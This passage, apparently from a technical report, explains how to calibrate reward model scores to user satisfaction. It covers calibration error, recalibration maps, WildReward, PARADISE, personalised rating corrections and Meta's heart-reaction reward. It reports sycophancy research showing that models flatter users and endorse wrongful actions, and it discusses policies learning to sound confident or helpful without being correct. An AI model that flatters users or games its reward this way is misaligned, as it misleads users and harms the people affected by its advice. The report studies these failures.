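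But raters, not users, apply the scale's anchors. A 4 for helpfulness means that the raters thought the answer gave the user what the user wanted. The user might have wanted one line instead of a page, and might also use a five-point scale differently.

Rewording the anchors, which describe what each grade means, can change the scores substantially. The CogEvol team used a language model to judge 500 web pages. Under its early instructions, the pages averaged 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% got full marks. After the team defined each grade more precisely, the same pages averaged 3.54, and only 3% got full marks.

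### Four properties of a score

Suppose a developer reads a score from 0 to 1 as the chance that a user will be satisfied, then surveys 100 users at each of four scores:

| Score | Users satisfied | Score minus 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.5 |
| **Average: 0.75** | **35%** | **0.35** |

The score ranks the answers correctly, since a higher score always goes with more satisfied users, and its correlation with satisfaction across the four groups is 0.91. But it predicts 75% satisfaction on average, and only 35% of users were satisfied. It is also miscalibrated at every level. For example, only 30% of users were satisfied with answers that scored 0.8.

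Subtracting 0.40 from every score corrects the average without changing the ranking or the correlation. But the scores are still wrong at every level, too high for the three worse groups and much too low for the best.

Calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. A model that gave every answer 0.35 would be perfectly calibrated in this survey but wouldn't rank any answer above another. Similarly, a score that is lower for hard questions will correlate with satisfaction across prompts, even if it doesn't show which of two answers to the same question is better.

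CogEvol's reward for web pages ranked them well, but on average its scores were much higher than human ratings. The reward combines judges' scores for appearance and content with checks on different screen sizes and an automatic test of whether the controls work. The team compared it with human ratings of 128 pages, apparently from one person, who didn't see the rewards. The rewards and ratings had a rank correlation of 0.749 and an ordinary correlation of 0.675. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the average reward was 0.54 and the average human rating was 0.25.

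Lowering every reward by 0.29 wouldn't fix this, because some rewards were already too low. The team gives a reward of zero to any page that fails to respond to its user. This applied to 18 pages, and the rater gave 13 of them some credit. On the other 110 pages, the reported averages imply a mean reward of about 0.63 and a mean human rating of about 0.28. A more generous rater might have narrowed that gap, so it doesn't prove that the rewards were too high in absolute terms.

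The reward was designed to give zero to attractive pages that don't work, because partial credit would have encouraged the policy to produce them, as an earlier reward had. A score that is good for training may therefore predict human ratings poorly.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

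$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\, \big|\,\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model predicts the chance of satisfaction for 200 answers:

| Bin | Answers | Average prediction | Users satisfied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

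The ECE is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the predictions are off by 10 percentage points on average. The result depends on the bin boundaries, and opposite errors within a bin cancel. If half the answers in the top bin had predictions of 0.85 and the other half 0.95, but the true frequencies were 0.95 and 0.85 respectively, that bin would add nothing to the ECE.

Most published expected calibration error (ECE) figures for reward models evaluate the predicted probability that one answer beats another. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change that probability. A Bradley–Terry model can therefore have an ECE of zero on comparisons even if its individual scores don't predict how satisfied users will be.

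### Calibration and accuracy on benchmarks

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration for the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt has four answers, one of them correct. The natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives answer $i$ this chance of being best:

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r_j}}$$

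Thies and colleagues pooled these probabilities over all prompts and answers and computed the ECE with ten bins. Models with lower ECE strongly tended to be more accurate, though some do noticeably better on one measure than on the other. The relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that one small slip can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong, which makes a model's confidence less reliable.

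The two should be somewhat linked, because a model that is very confident in its choices has to be right very often to be calibrated. But this test can't detect a wrong average level, because the four probabilities always average 25%, and so does the share of correct answers. The calculation is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials. That version is right only if $r$ is already the exponential of the model's score. If $r$ is the raw score, adding a constant to every score would change the probabilities.

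Other benchmark results also show calibration and accuracy improving together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6% on the original RewardBench for an untuned 32-billion-parameter model. Its best trained version had an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%. *RewardUQ* reports ECEs below 10% on the same benchmark for reward models built on two small Qwen3 models. The smaller of the two gave most pairs a probability near 50%, and was slightly overconfident when its probabilities were further from 50%.

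These benchmarks treat one answer as correct, but people often disagree. If 70% of people prefer an answer, a reward model that gives it a 70% chance of being preferred matches their preferences exactly. A benchmark that always counts that answer as right would make the model look underconfident.

### Repairing a score

A developer can fix a miscalibrated score by collecting outcomes for a sample of answers and fitting a map from scores to outcomes. The simplest map shifts and stretches the scores until their mean and standard deviation match those of human ratings. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends this method for making a new judge's scores comparable with older ones. This method doesn't guarantee calibration at each score level. In the survey example, it changes the four groups' scores to −0.01, 0.23, 0.47 and 0.71, while the true shares are 0.10,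 0.20, 0.30 and 0.80.

#### A logistic curve

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{satisfied}) = \sigma(a s + b)$$

where $s$ is the original score. The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to give the observed outcomes the highest possible probability. For the survey, the best values are about $a$ = 12.0 and $b$ = −9.87, which give 6%, 19%, 43% and 72%. With only two numbers to fit, the method needs few labels, but it can't follow a sudden jump like the one between 30% and 80%.

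#### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a worse outcome. It starts with the average outcome at each score and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. If the shares in the survey had been 10%, 30%, 20% and 80%, it would average the middle two and return 10%, 25%, 25% and 80%. Isotonic regression can fit more shapes than a logistic curve but needs more data. It also creates ties, so the original score may be better for best-of-n.

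*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to map scores from a jury of language models onto those of an expert panel, which had scored 330 diagnoses. The calibrated jury scores had the same average as the experts' scores, as they must on the data used for the fit. Calibration also shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten models tested from 29% to 13%, so the uncalibrated scores had overstated the differences between models relative to the experts' scale.

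#### A table of success rates

When a score has only a few possible values, a developer can look up how often each one led to success. Jiang and Ferraro (2026) did this in *SCRIBE* while training models to use tools. A judge scored each step of a solution from 0 to 3 against a rubric for the skill involved. For every type of step, they calculated how often runs with each score went on to complete the whole task. If a 2 led to success about as often as a 3, they raised the reward for a 2. If runs with a given score succeeded less often than its reward implied, they lowered that reward.

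The table can correct a rubric that is too harsh on one skill and too lenient on another, but it needs a lot of data. SCRIBE sorts mathematical steps into 424 skills, so a separate entry for each skill and score would require 1,696 success rates. A success rate also reflects the rest of the run, so a type of step that occurs mostly in easy problems will look more valuable than it is. Jiang and Ferraro trained policies that did better than those trained with ordinary step-by-step rewards, but they didn't test the method without the table, and the outcome they used was task completion rather than satisfaction.

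### WildReward: learning from what users say next

A developer can train the reward model on an ordered scale of user reactions instead of correcting its scores afterwards. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) inferred a user's reaction to an answer from the user's next message. Their data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

Most messages reveal little. In a sample of 10,000, a language model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. For the full dataset, the same model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted messages into five categories. The researchers dropped the neutral ones and gave the rest a number:

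| Label | Reaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejection | "This is wrong." |
| 2 | Correction | "You forgot to mention the limitations." |
| 3 | Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" |
| 4 | Satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." |

The researchers relabelled about 12,000 of the neutral messages as positive because the user had praised an answer on the same topic within two turns. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. They then dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples.

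The labels reflect gpt-oss-120b's judgment as well as the users' reactions. When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed the model to judge the answer itself and label it 3 if it was good or 1 if it was poor. The balance of labels also depends on the researchers' choices. Positive reactions made up about 6% of the clear reactions in the first sample, but the paper's figures imply they are nearly 30% of the final dataset.

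#### Ordinal regression

The model learns by answering three yes-or-no questions about each example: is the label above 1, above 2 and above 3? The loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big[ \mathbb{1}(y > k) \log P(y > k) + \mathbb{1}(y \le k) \log\big(1 - P(y > k)\big) \Big]$$

where $y$ is the label and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is the expected label:

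$$R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Each part of the loss is lowest, on average, when the predicted probability equals the true frequency, so training pushes the model towards calibration. Adding a constant to the scores for one prompt would now make the fit worse. The loss uses only the order of the labels, but the reward counts each step between labels as one point, so moving from rejection to correction adds as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction.

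#### What the tests measured

Peng and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger one scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below most of the models they compared it with. But it had the best score, 69.7%, on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Training on examples from ten times as many users gave better models, even with the same amount of data. Llama 3.1 8B improved more on average across six benchmarks when trained on pairs selected with WildReward than on pairs selected with ArmoRM.

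Without the 572 corrected refusals, the 4B model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts where refusing was right, but rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts where answering was right. Such large changes from so few labels suggest that the model's scoring of refusals is fragile.

To test calibration, the researchers used RM-Bench pairs whose two answers match in style. They fitted a logistic curve to the score gaps on half of the pairs and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. WildReward's error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. These figures measure calibration to the benchmark's right and wrong answers, after a correction fitted on the same benchmark. They don't show that a reward of 3 corresponds to any particular level of satisfaction.

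A second test did use user reactions. It took 948 answers that had received clearly positive or negative reactions, and measured how often a randomly chosen positive answer outscored a randomly chosen negative one, usually for a different prompt. WildReward did clearly better than models trained on comparisons, as expected if those models' scores don't share a scale across prompts. But this is still a test of ranking, since adding 10 to every score or doubling them all would give the same result. The researchers had also removed complaints they considered a matter of personal preference, although those users were dissatisfied too.

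Meta has also trained a model on user reactions, but such a model still has to be calibrated against what users report before it can predict their satisfaction.

### Calibrating the heads or the total

In a multi-objective reward model, a calibration map can be fitted to each individual score or to the combined score. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which combines several language-model judges, fits a separate isotonic map to each judge's scores before combining them. This corrects for judges that are consistently harsh or lenient, but the combined score can still be miscalibrated even if every individual score is perfectly calibrated.

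Suppose half of all answers are correct, half are clear, and the two qualities are unrelated. Users are satisfied only if an answer is both. One head sees only correctness and the other only clarity. Half of the correct answers satisfy users, so the first head gives a correct answer 0.5 and an incorrect one 0. The second head does the same for clarity. Both heads are perfectly calibrated to satisfaction, but their average isn't:

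| Answer | Correctness head | Clarity head | Average | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Correct but unclear | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Clear but incorrect | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The average score is 0.25 and 25% of users are satisfied, so the scores are right on average. But the good answers score 0.5 when they should score 1, and the half-good ones score 0.25 when they should score 0. A function fitted to the total score would correct both errors.

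A developer who wants to predict satisfaction should therefore calibrate the total score, and recalibrate it whenever the weights change. Calibrating each head to its own criterion is useful for other purposes, such as reading a correctness score as the chance that an answer is correct.

### When the policy changes

A map from scores to satisfaction describes the answers in the sample it was fitted to, and it can be wrong for answers from a different policy. Suppose 90% of the sampled answers that score 0.8 are accurate and satisfy 80% of users, while the other 10% merely sound confident and satisfy 20%. The map will predict 74% satisfaction for a score of 0.8. If half of the next policy's answers with that score merely sound confident, actual satisfaction will be 50%, so the prediction will be 24 points too high even though the reward model and the map haven't changed.

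A calibration map can also become inaccurate when the task changes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies this in language-model judges and notes that it can happen even when no one has trained a policy to raise the judge's scores.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested how well a map from judge scores to outcome labels carries over from one policy to others. They used five policies and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A cheap judge scored the answers, and GPT-5 supplied the outcome labels. They fitted an isotonic map on one policy's answers, with an option to adjust for length, and checked its average error on each of the other four. The map carried over to a near copy of the first policy, a stronger model and a policy with a different prompt. For the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful, the map's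 predictions were 0.31 too high on average.

Their results also show the difference between ranking policies and estimating their levels. With GPT-5 labels for only 5% of the prompts, the calibrated scores put 99% of pairs of policies in the right order. But when the researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals from the raw judge scores, the intervals contained the true level in none of 50 trials. When they calibrated the scores and allowed for uncertainty in the calibration map, the intervals contained the true level about 95% of the time.

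Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling a small sample of each new policy's answers and checking whether the average error is close to zero. If it isn't, the developer should refit the map or stop reporting levels for that policy. This check could miss errors that cancel, such as predictions that are too high for bad answers and too low for good ones. To calibrate a reward to satisfaction, a developer would have to replace the GPT-5 labels with ratings from users and collect new ratings each time the policy changes.

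## How is human satisfaction measured, and what does it leave out?

Nobody can observe satisfaction directly, so developers who want to calibrate a reward to it have to rely on a satisfaction signal, such as a rating or a return visit. The signals come from different people, and all of them can have causes other than satisfaction:

| Signal | Who provides it | How often | What else could cause it |
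|---|---|---|---|
| Rating requested after an answer or conversation | Users who agree to answer, or paid participants | Once per request | Mood, politeness, or how strictly the person uses the scale |
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or other reaction | Users who choose to click | Only when they feel like it | Unusually strong feelings, or a more visible button |
| Behaviour, such as rephrasing a question or leaving | Every user | In every conversation | A new question can look like a rephrased one, and people leave both when they succeed and when they give up |
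| Return visit | Every user the developer can recognise | Days or weeks later | Habit, price, a new task, or the lack of an alternative |

Voluntary feedback can misrepresent average satisfaction when dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 2% of them click the thumbs-up, while 10% of the 200 dissatisfied users click the thumbs-down. The developer receives 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones.

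Data on user behaviour covers everyone but is often uninformative. For example, most of the user messages used for WildReward were neutral. Return visits reflect a user's whole experience with a product, so they are hard to attribute to any one answer.

### PARADISE: finding weights from user ratings

A developer who has satisfaction ratings can use them to choose the weights on separate criteria. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed this for spoken dialogue systems, such as one that finds train times, and believed they were the first to do so. They score a conversation on task success and subtract its costs:

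$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\, N(c_i) \qquad\qquad N(x) = \frac{x - \bar x}{\sigma_x}$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how often the system and the user exchanged the right facts, such as the departure city, after allowing for chance. Each $c_i$ is a quantity to be minimised, such as the number of utterances. The function $N$ standardises the measures so they share a scale. Linear regression finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict users' satisfaction ratings.

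Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with 16 invented users of two train-timetable systems. They measure task success, the total number of utterances, and the number of "repairs", which are utterances spent correcting a misunderstanding. The regression gives a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to repairs, and these two measures explain 92% of the variation in ratings.

For user 5, task success is 0.73 standard deviations above average and repairs are 0.69 below, so performance is 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69 = 0.83. The ratings have an average of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1.84, so the predicted rating is 2.75 + 0.83 × 1.84 = 4.3. The same calculation for three other users gives:

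| User | Task success | Repairs | Actual rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 30 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 10 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 0.19 | 18 | 2 | 1.6 |

#### Why the weights are unstable

Walker and colleagues left the number of utterances out of the final formula, partly because it has a correlation of 0.91 with repairs. Refitting their 16 rows with different sets of measures shows how much the weights depend on that choice:

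| Measures included | Weight on task success | Weight on repairs | Weight on utterances | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success and repairs | 0.40 | 0.78 | – | 92% |
| Success and utterances | 0.23 | – | 0.81 | 87% |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 92% |

Predicting the ratings from utterances instead of repairs works almost as well, but nearly halves the weight on task success. Weight is hard to divide between measures that rise and fall together, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2. If two criteria have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of each weight is $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The two HelpSteer2 ratings have a correlation of 0.94, which makes their weights almost three times as uncertain.

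Unstable weights do little harm to predictions while the criteria stay correlated, because a weight that is too high on one offsets a weight that is too low on the other. But training a policy can weaken that correlation. If most of the weight happens to be on helpfulness, the policy may learn to sound helpful even when that makes its answers less correct.

#### Why good predictors can be bad targets

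Even precise weights may be the wrong ones to optimise. In the invented data, system A has the higher average task success (0.83 against 0.66), but system B gets the higher performance score because its users needed fewer repairs (0.44 against −0.44, a difference just short of statistical significance). A developer who trained a system on this formula would reward it for avoiding repairs. One way to avoid them is to stop checking whether it has heard the user correctly, which would give more people details of the wrong train.

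The regression shows which measures accompanied satisfaction in past conversations, but not what would happen if a developer changed one of them. Difficult requests, for example, may cause both long conversations and low ratings, in which case cutting conversations short wouldn't make anyone happier. The regression also gives no weight to a criterion that never varied in the data. If every answer was polite, it can't show that politeness matters, and a policy trained on the resulting weights isn't rewarded for staying polite.

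Walker and colleagues warned against applying fitted weights to other systems or tasks. According to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), later tests on real systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules found that weights fitted to one system predicted ratings much better for some systems than for others. The method also couldn't distinguish between groups of users. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as now mainly a baseline for newer methods.

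### Predicting satisfaction from search behaviour

PARADISE uses ratings only to fit its weights, then predicts satisfaction from the conversation. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tried something similar for AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above ordinary results.

The researchers collected two datasets in which users rated overviews from 1 to 5. One comes from a laboratory study in which 31 participants made 554 searches. The other contains 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who answered a pop-up question below the overview. The researchers also recorded how long the overview and the ordinary results were on screen, which results users opened and for how long, and what they searched for next.

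These actions are hard to interpret. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page is usually a good sign. If the user reached the page from a link below an AI overview, it could mean that the overview left out what they needed, or that it made them curious about something else. One user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The second search could mean that the overview failed, or that the user took its advice and moved on to colours. The user complained that the overview was too verbose.

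#### Method

Wang, Shi and colleagues have a language model interpret each action in light of the query, the overview and any page the user viewed. The model marks the action as positive, negative or neutral evidence of satisfaction, and then predicts the rating. For the larger dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on 5,271 searches, using a reward that is itself a weighted sum:

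$$R = 0.15\left(1 - \frac{|\hat y - y|}{4}\right) + 0.8\, m$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted rating, $y$ is the user's rating, and $m$ is the share of important actions that the model marked the same way as a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Output in the wrong format earns −1. To get reliable marks, the researchers had DeepSeek explain each search five times and kept only the explanations that led to the user's actual rating. They used a mark only if most of these explanations agreed on it and removing the action changed DeepSeek's predicted rating by at least a point.

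#### Accuracy

The trained model predicted ratings for the remaining 1,318 searches better than any competing method. The table compares it with two of the strongest:

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads only the query and overview | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| Decision trees using behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| Trained model that interprets each action | 0.46 | 1.08 |

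A correlation of 0.46 means the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and the average error is more than a point on a five-point scale. The predictions are therefore an unreliable guide to whether a particular user was satisfied. They may be more useful for averages over many searches, if the errors cancel out. The test also covers only people who answered the pop-up, who may differ from those who ignored it.

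The user's actions improved the predictions. When DeepSeek made the predictions without any training, the correlation was 0.41 with all the information, 0.35 without the user's actions and 0.36 without the text of the overview.

### One scale, many users

Some of the remaining error may come from people rating the same answer differently. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* with 115 Chinese speakers, many of them students, who used AI assistants to plan meals, gifts, trips and ways of learning a skill. The researchers paid them to rate each answer after the conversation and collected 8,060 ratings. On the scale, 3 is neutral, 4 means helpful but improvable, and 5 means no better answer is obvious. The average rating was 4.23, and 84% of answers got a 4 or 5.

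Wang, Guo and colleagues offer indirect evidence that differences between participants' average ratings matter, though they don't report how large those differences were. One of their prediction methods copied the rating that the same user had given to the most similar answer in another kind of task, without judging the new answer. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the true ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best judge without access to the user's history. All the judges in this comparison used a small model, Qwen3-8B, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

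The paper's own method gives the judge a summary of the user's past ratings, including what separated a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5. This summary, together with a correction for how the user tends to use the scale, raised the correlation to 0.36.

#### Two corrections

The simpler correction, mean shift, moves all the judge's scores for a user by the same amount, so that their average matches the user's past average:

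$$\tilde y = \hat y + \mu_{\text{past}} - \text{mean}(\hat y)$$

The result is then rounded and kept between 1 and 5. Rank matching keeps only the order of the judge's scores and takes the values from the user's past ratings:

$$\tilde y = F^{-1}_{\text{past}}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}(\hat y) + 0.5}{n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, the lowest-scoring answer has rank 0, and $F^{-1}_{\text{past}}$ returns the past rating at a given percentile. Suppose a judge gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the user's past ratings were 1, 2, 2 and 5. The judge's average is 3.5 and the user's is 2.5, so mean shift gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. Rank matching gives 1, 2, 2 and 5.

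The researchers compared the two corrections on 1,594 answers rated by 20 of the participants. The last column is the F1 score for finding answers rated 3 or lower, which is 1 if the method finds all of them without false alarms:

| Qwen3-8B judge | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No user history | 0.139 | 0.046 |
| Summary of user history | 0.300 | 0.351 |
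| Summary and mean shift | 0.353 | 0.393 |
| Summary and rank matching | 0.338 | 0.405 |

Most of the improvement came from the summary, and the corrections added a little more. A stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reached a correlation of 0.421 with rank matching. So even with a user's history, predictions for individual answers are far from accurate.

Both corrections assume that a user will rate future answers much as they rated past ones, so they can hide real progress. For example, if a new policy's answers were all a point better, mean shift would subtract the improvement. To compare policies, Wang, Guo and colleagues match scores against a fixed set of reference answers, so that a better policy can still score higher.

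#### Calibrated on average, wrong for most people

Differences in strictness are fairly easy to correct, because a user who takes a point off every answer still ranks the answers in the same order. Differences in taste are harder. Suppose 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detail:

| Answer | Rating from users who want brevity | Rating from users who want detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
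| Short | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Long | 2 | 5 | 3.2 |

A reward model that scores both answers 3.2 is perfectly calibrated to the average rating, but no user would rate either answer 3.2, and each user clearly prefers one of them. No correction to the average score can fix this, because the better answer depends on who is asking. The reward model needs information about the user, such as past ratings or a stated preference for short answers.

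### Satisfied with bad advice

Even a perfect prediction of each user's rating would leave out effects that the user doesn't notice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users too much, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026).

#### How often models took the user's side

Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, all now old, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3. They used three sets of prompts. One asked for general advice, and another described harmful actions such as forging a signature. The third consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each of these posts, the forum had judged the poster to be at fault.

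The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean 49 percentage points, not a relative increase of 49%. On the general questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart shows the models 48 points higher, at about 87%, which is more than twice as often. On the Reddit posts, models sided with the author 51% of the time and people 0% of the time, so a relative increase can't be calculated. Models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. This is an inference, because the paper never says it calculated the figure this way.

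The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers selected the posts. On the other two sets, the rates cover only responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave such a response to 885 of the 3,027 general questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions.

#### What flattery did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of four Reddit posts. They read a response that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

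According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used GPT-4o for both chatbots in the third experiment. They instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering response compared with the critical one. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7.

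| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
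| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Flattering responses made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, yet people rated these responses higher and trusted them more. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

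A warmer tone didn't significantly change how flattery affected people's judgement. Participants trusted the source more when they were told it was a human and not an AI, but this didn't significantly change the effect of flattery either.

The experiments have no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" responses as approval, so it is unclear how much of each effect comes from flattery and how much from criticism. In the third experiment, nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the critical chatbot was instructed to disapprove regardless of what the user had done. Some of its users may have become less sure of themselves even though they were right. The evidence that flattery worsened people's judgement is stronger for the imagined conflicts, where the forum had decided that the author was wrong. The outcomes are all answers or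 letters written straight after the advice, so they don't show whether people repaired their relationships or returned to the chatbot.

The quality ratings are the most troubling result for reward modelling, because a reward model trained on these participants' ratings would learn to score the flattering response higher. The experiments didn't train a model on such ratings, so they show an incentive for flattery but not how that incentive would affect a policy.

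### Should a reward aim for satisfaction?

The argument for asking users how satisfied they are is that they know what they wanted. A hired rater who reads "suggest a gift for my sister" doesn't know the sister, the budget or whether the user wants one idea or ten. InstructGPT's labelers had to guess such details. The user can also tell whether a recipe suits their kitchen or an explanation made sense to them. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that a user's own past ratings predicted satisfaction better than a general judge's opinion of the answer, which supports this argument.

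Replacing users' judgements with experts' is also risky, because an expert might prefer a thorough answer that the user never finishes reading. Developers who dismiss users' low ratings as mistakes can ignore real complaints.

Satisfaction may not reflect correctness, because many people ask a question when they don't know the answer and so can't tell whether the response is correct. Wang, Shi and colleagues' results on the commercial search data are weak evidence for this. Four automatic measures of whether an overview was faithful to its sources correlated with satisfaction at only 0.03 to 0.08, while three measures of whether it addressed the question correlated at 0.23 to 0.32. Users may not have noticed unsupported claims, but it's also possible that the automatic measures were inaccurate or that nearly all the overviews were faithful.

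Satisfaction ratings also come too early to reflect some consequences. Someone who gets bad tax advice may rate it 5 and discover the error a year later. Ratings leave out other people affected by the advice, too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the person who might have received an apology never rated the advice.

User satisfaction is better evidence for some criteria than for others, which is a reason to keep the scores separate. Users are good judges of length, tone, format and whether an answer addressed their question, so developers can use their ratings to weight those criteria. Correctness needs to be checked by an expert, by a program or against a reliable source, and a developer can make it a requirement, so that high satisfaction can't make up for a wrong answer. If satisfaction alone determined the weight on correctness, that weight would reflect only the errors that users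 noticed.

Developers can measure some later effects by asking users after a week or a month whether the advice worked. Fewer people will answer, and those with a bad outcome may be more likely to, so a developer should survey a random sample of users and try to reach those who don't respond. If the advice was about a conflict with a friend, even a delayed rating would leave out the friend's view.

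## Do reward scores still track satisfaction once a model is trained on them?

Once a policy learns to raise a reward score, the score can stop tracking satisfaction in two ways. It may no longer predict the signal that developers trained the reward model on, such as a thumbs-up. Or it may still predict that signal, but the signal may no longer show that users got a good answer. Telling these apart takes a live test with real users. Companies publish few such tests, and the most detailed comes from Meta.

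### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to write answers that users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark with a heart. Users add a heart by holding a finger on a message, and do so for only about one message in a thousand.

The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they compared new users' first-day feedback with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how much they had used the chatbot on the first day. Users whose share of answers with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

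This link is real, but it is weak evidence of what training could achieve. People who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and also stay longer. Hearts are also so rare that even a big relative increase is tiny in percentage points. If the link were wholly causal, raising hearts from 0.10% to 0.13% of messages would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

#### Training the reaction model

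Han and colleagues added a head to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to estimate the chance that a message will get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They trained it on a million individual messages, 100,000 of which had hearts, rather than on pairs of answers. In a side experiment on public data, training on single labelled answers instead of pairs lowered accuracy at choosing between two answers by only about 3%.

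On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model scored messages with a heart above those without one 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals because users seldom give them a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

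The outputs of this model aren't real-world probabilities. Hearts made up 10% of the training data but about 0.1% of real messages, so the model greatly overestimates how often they occur. A developer can correct for this by rescaling the odds:

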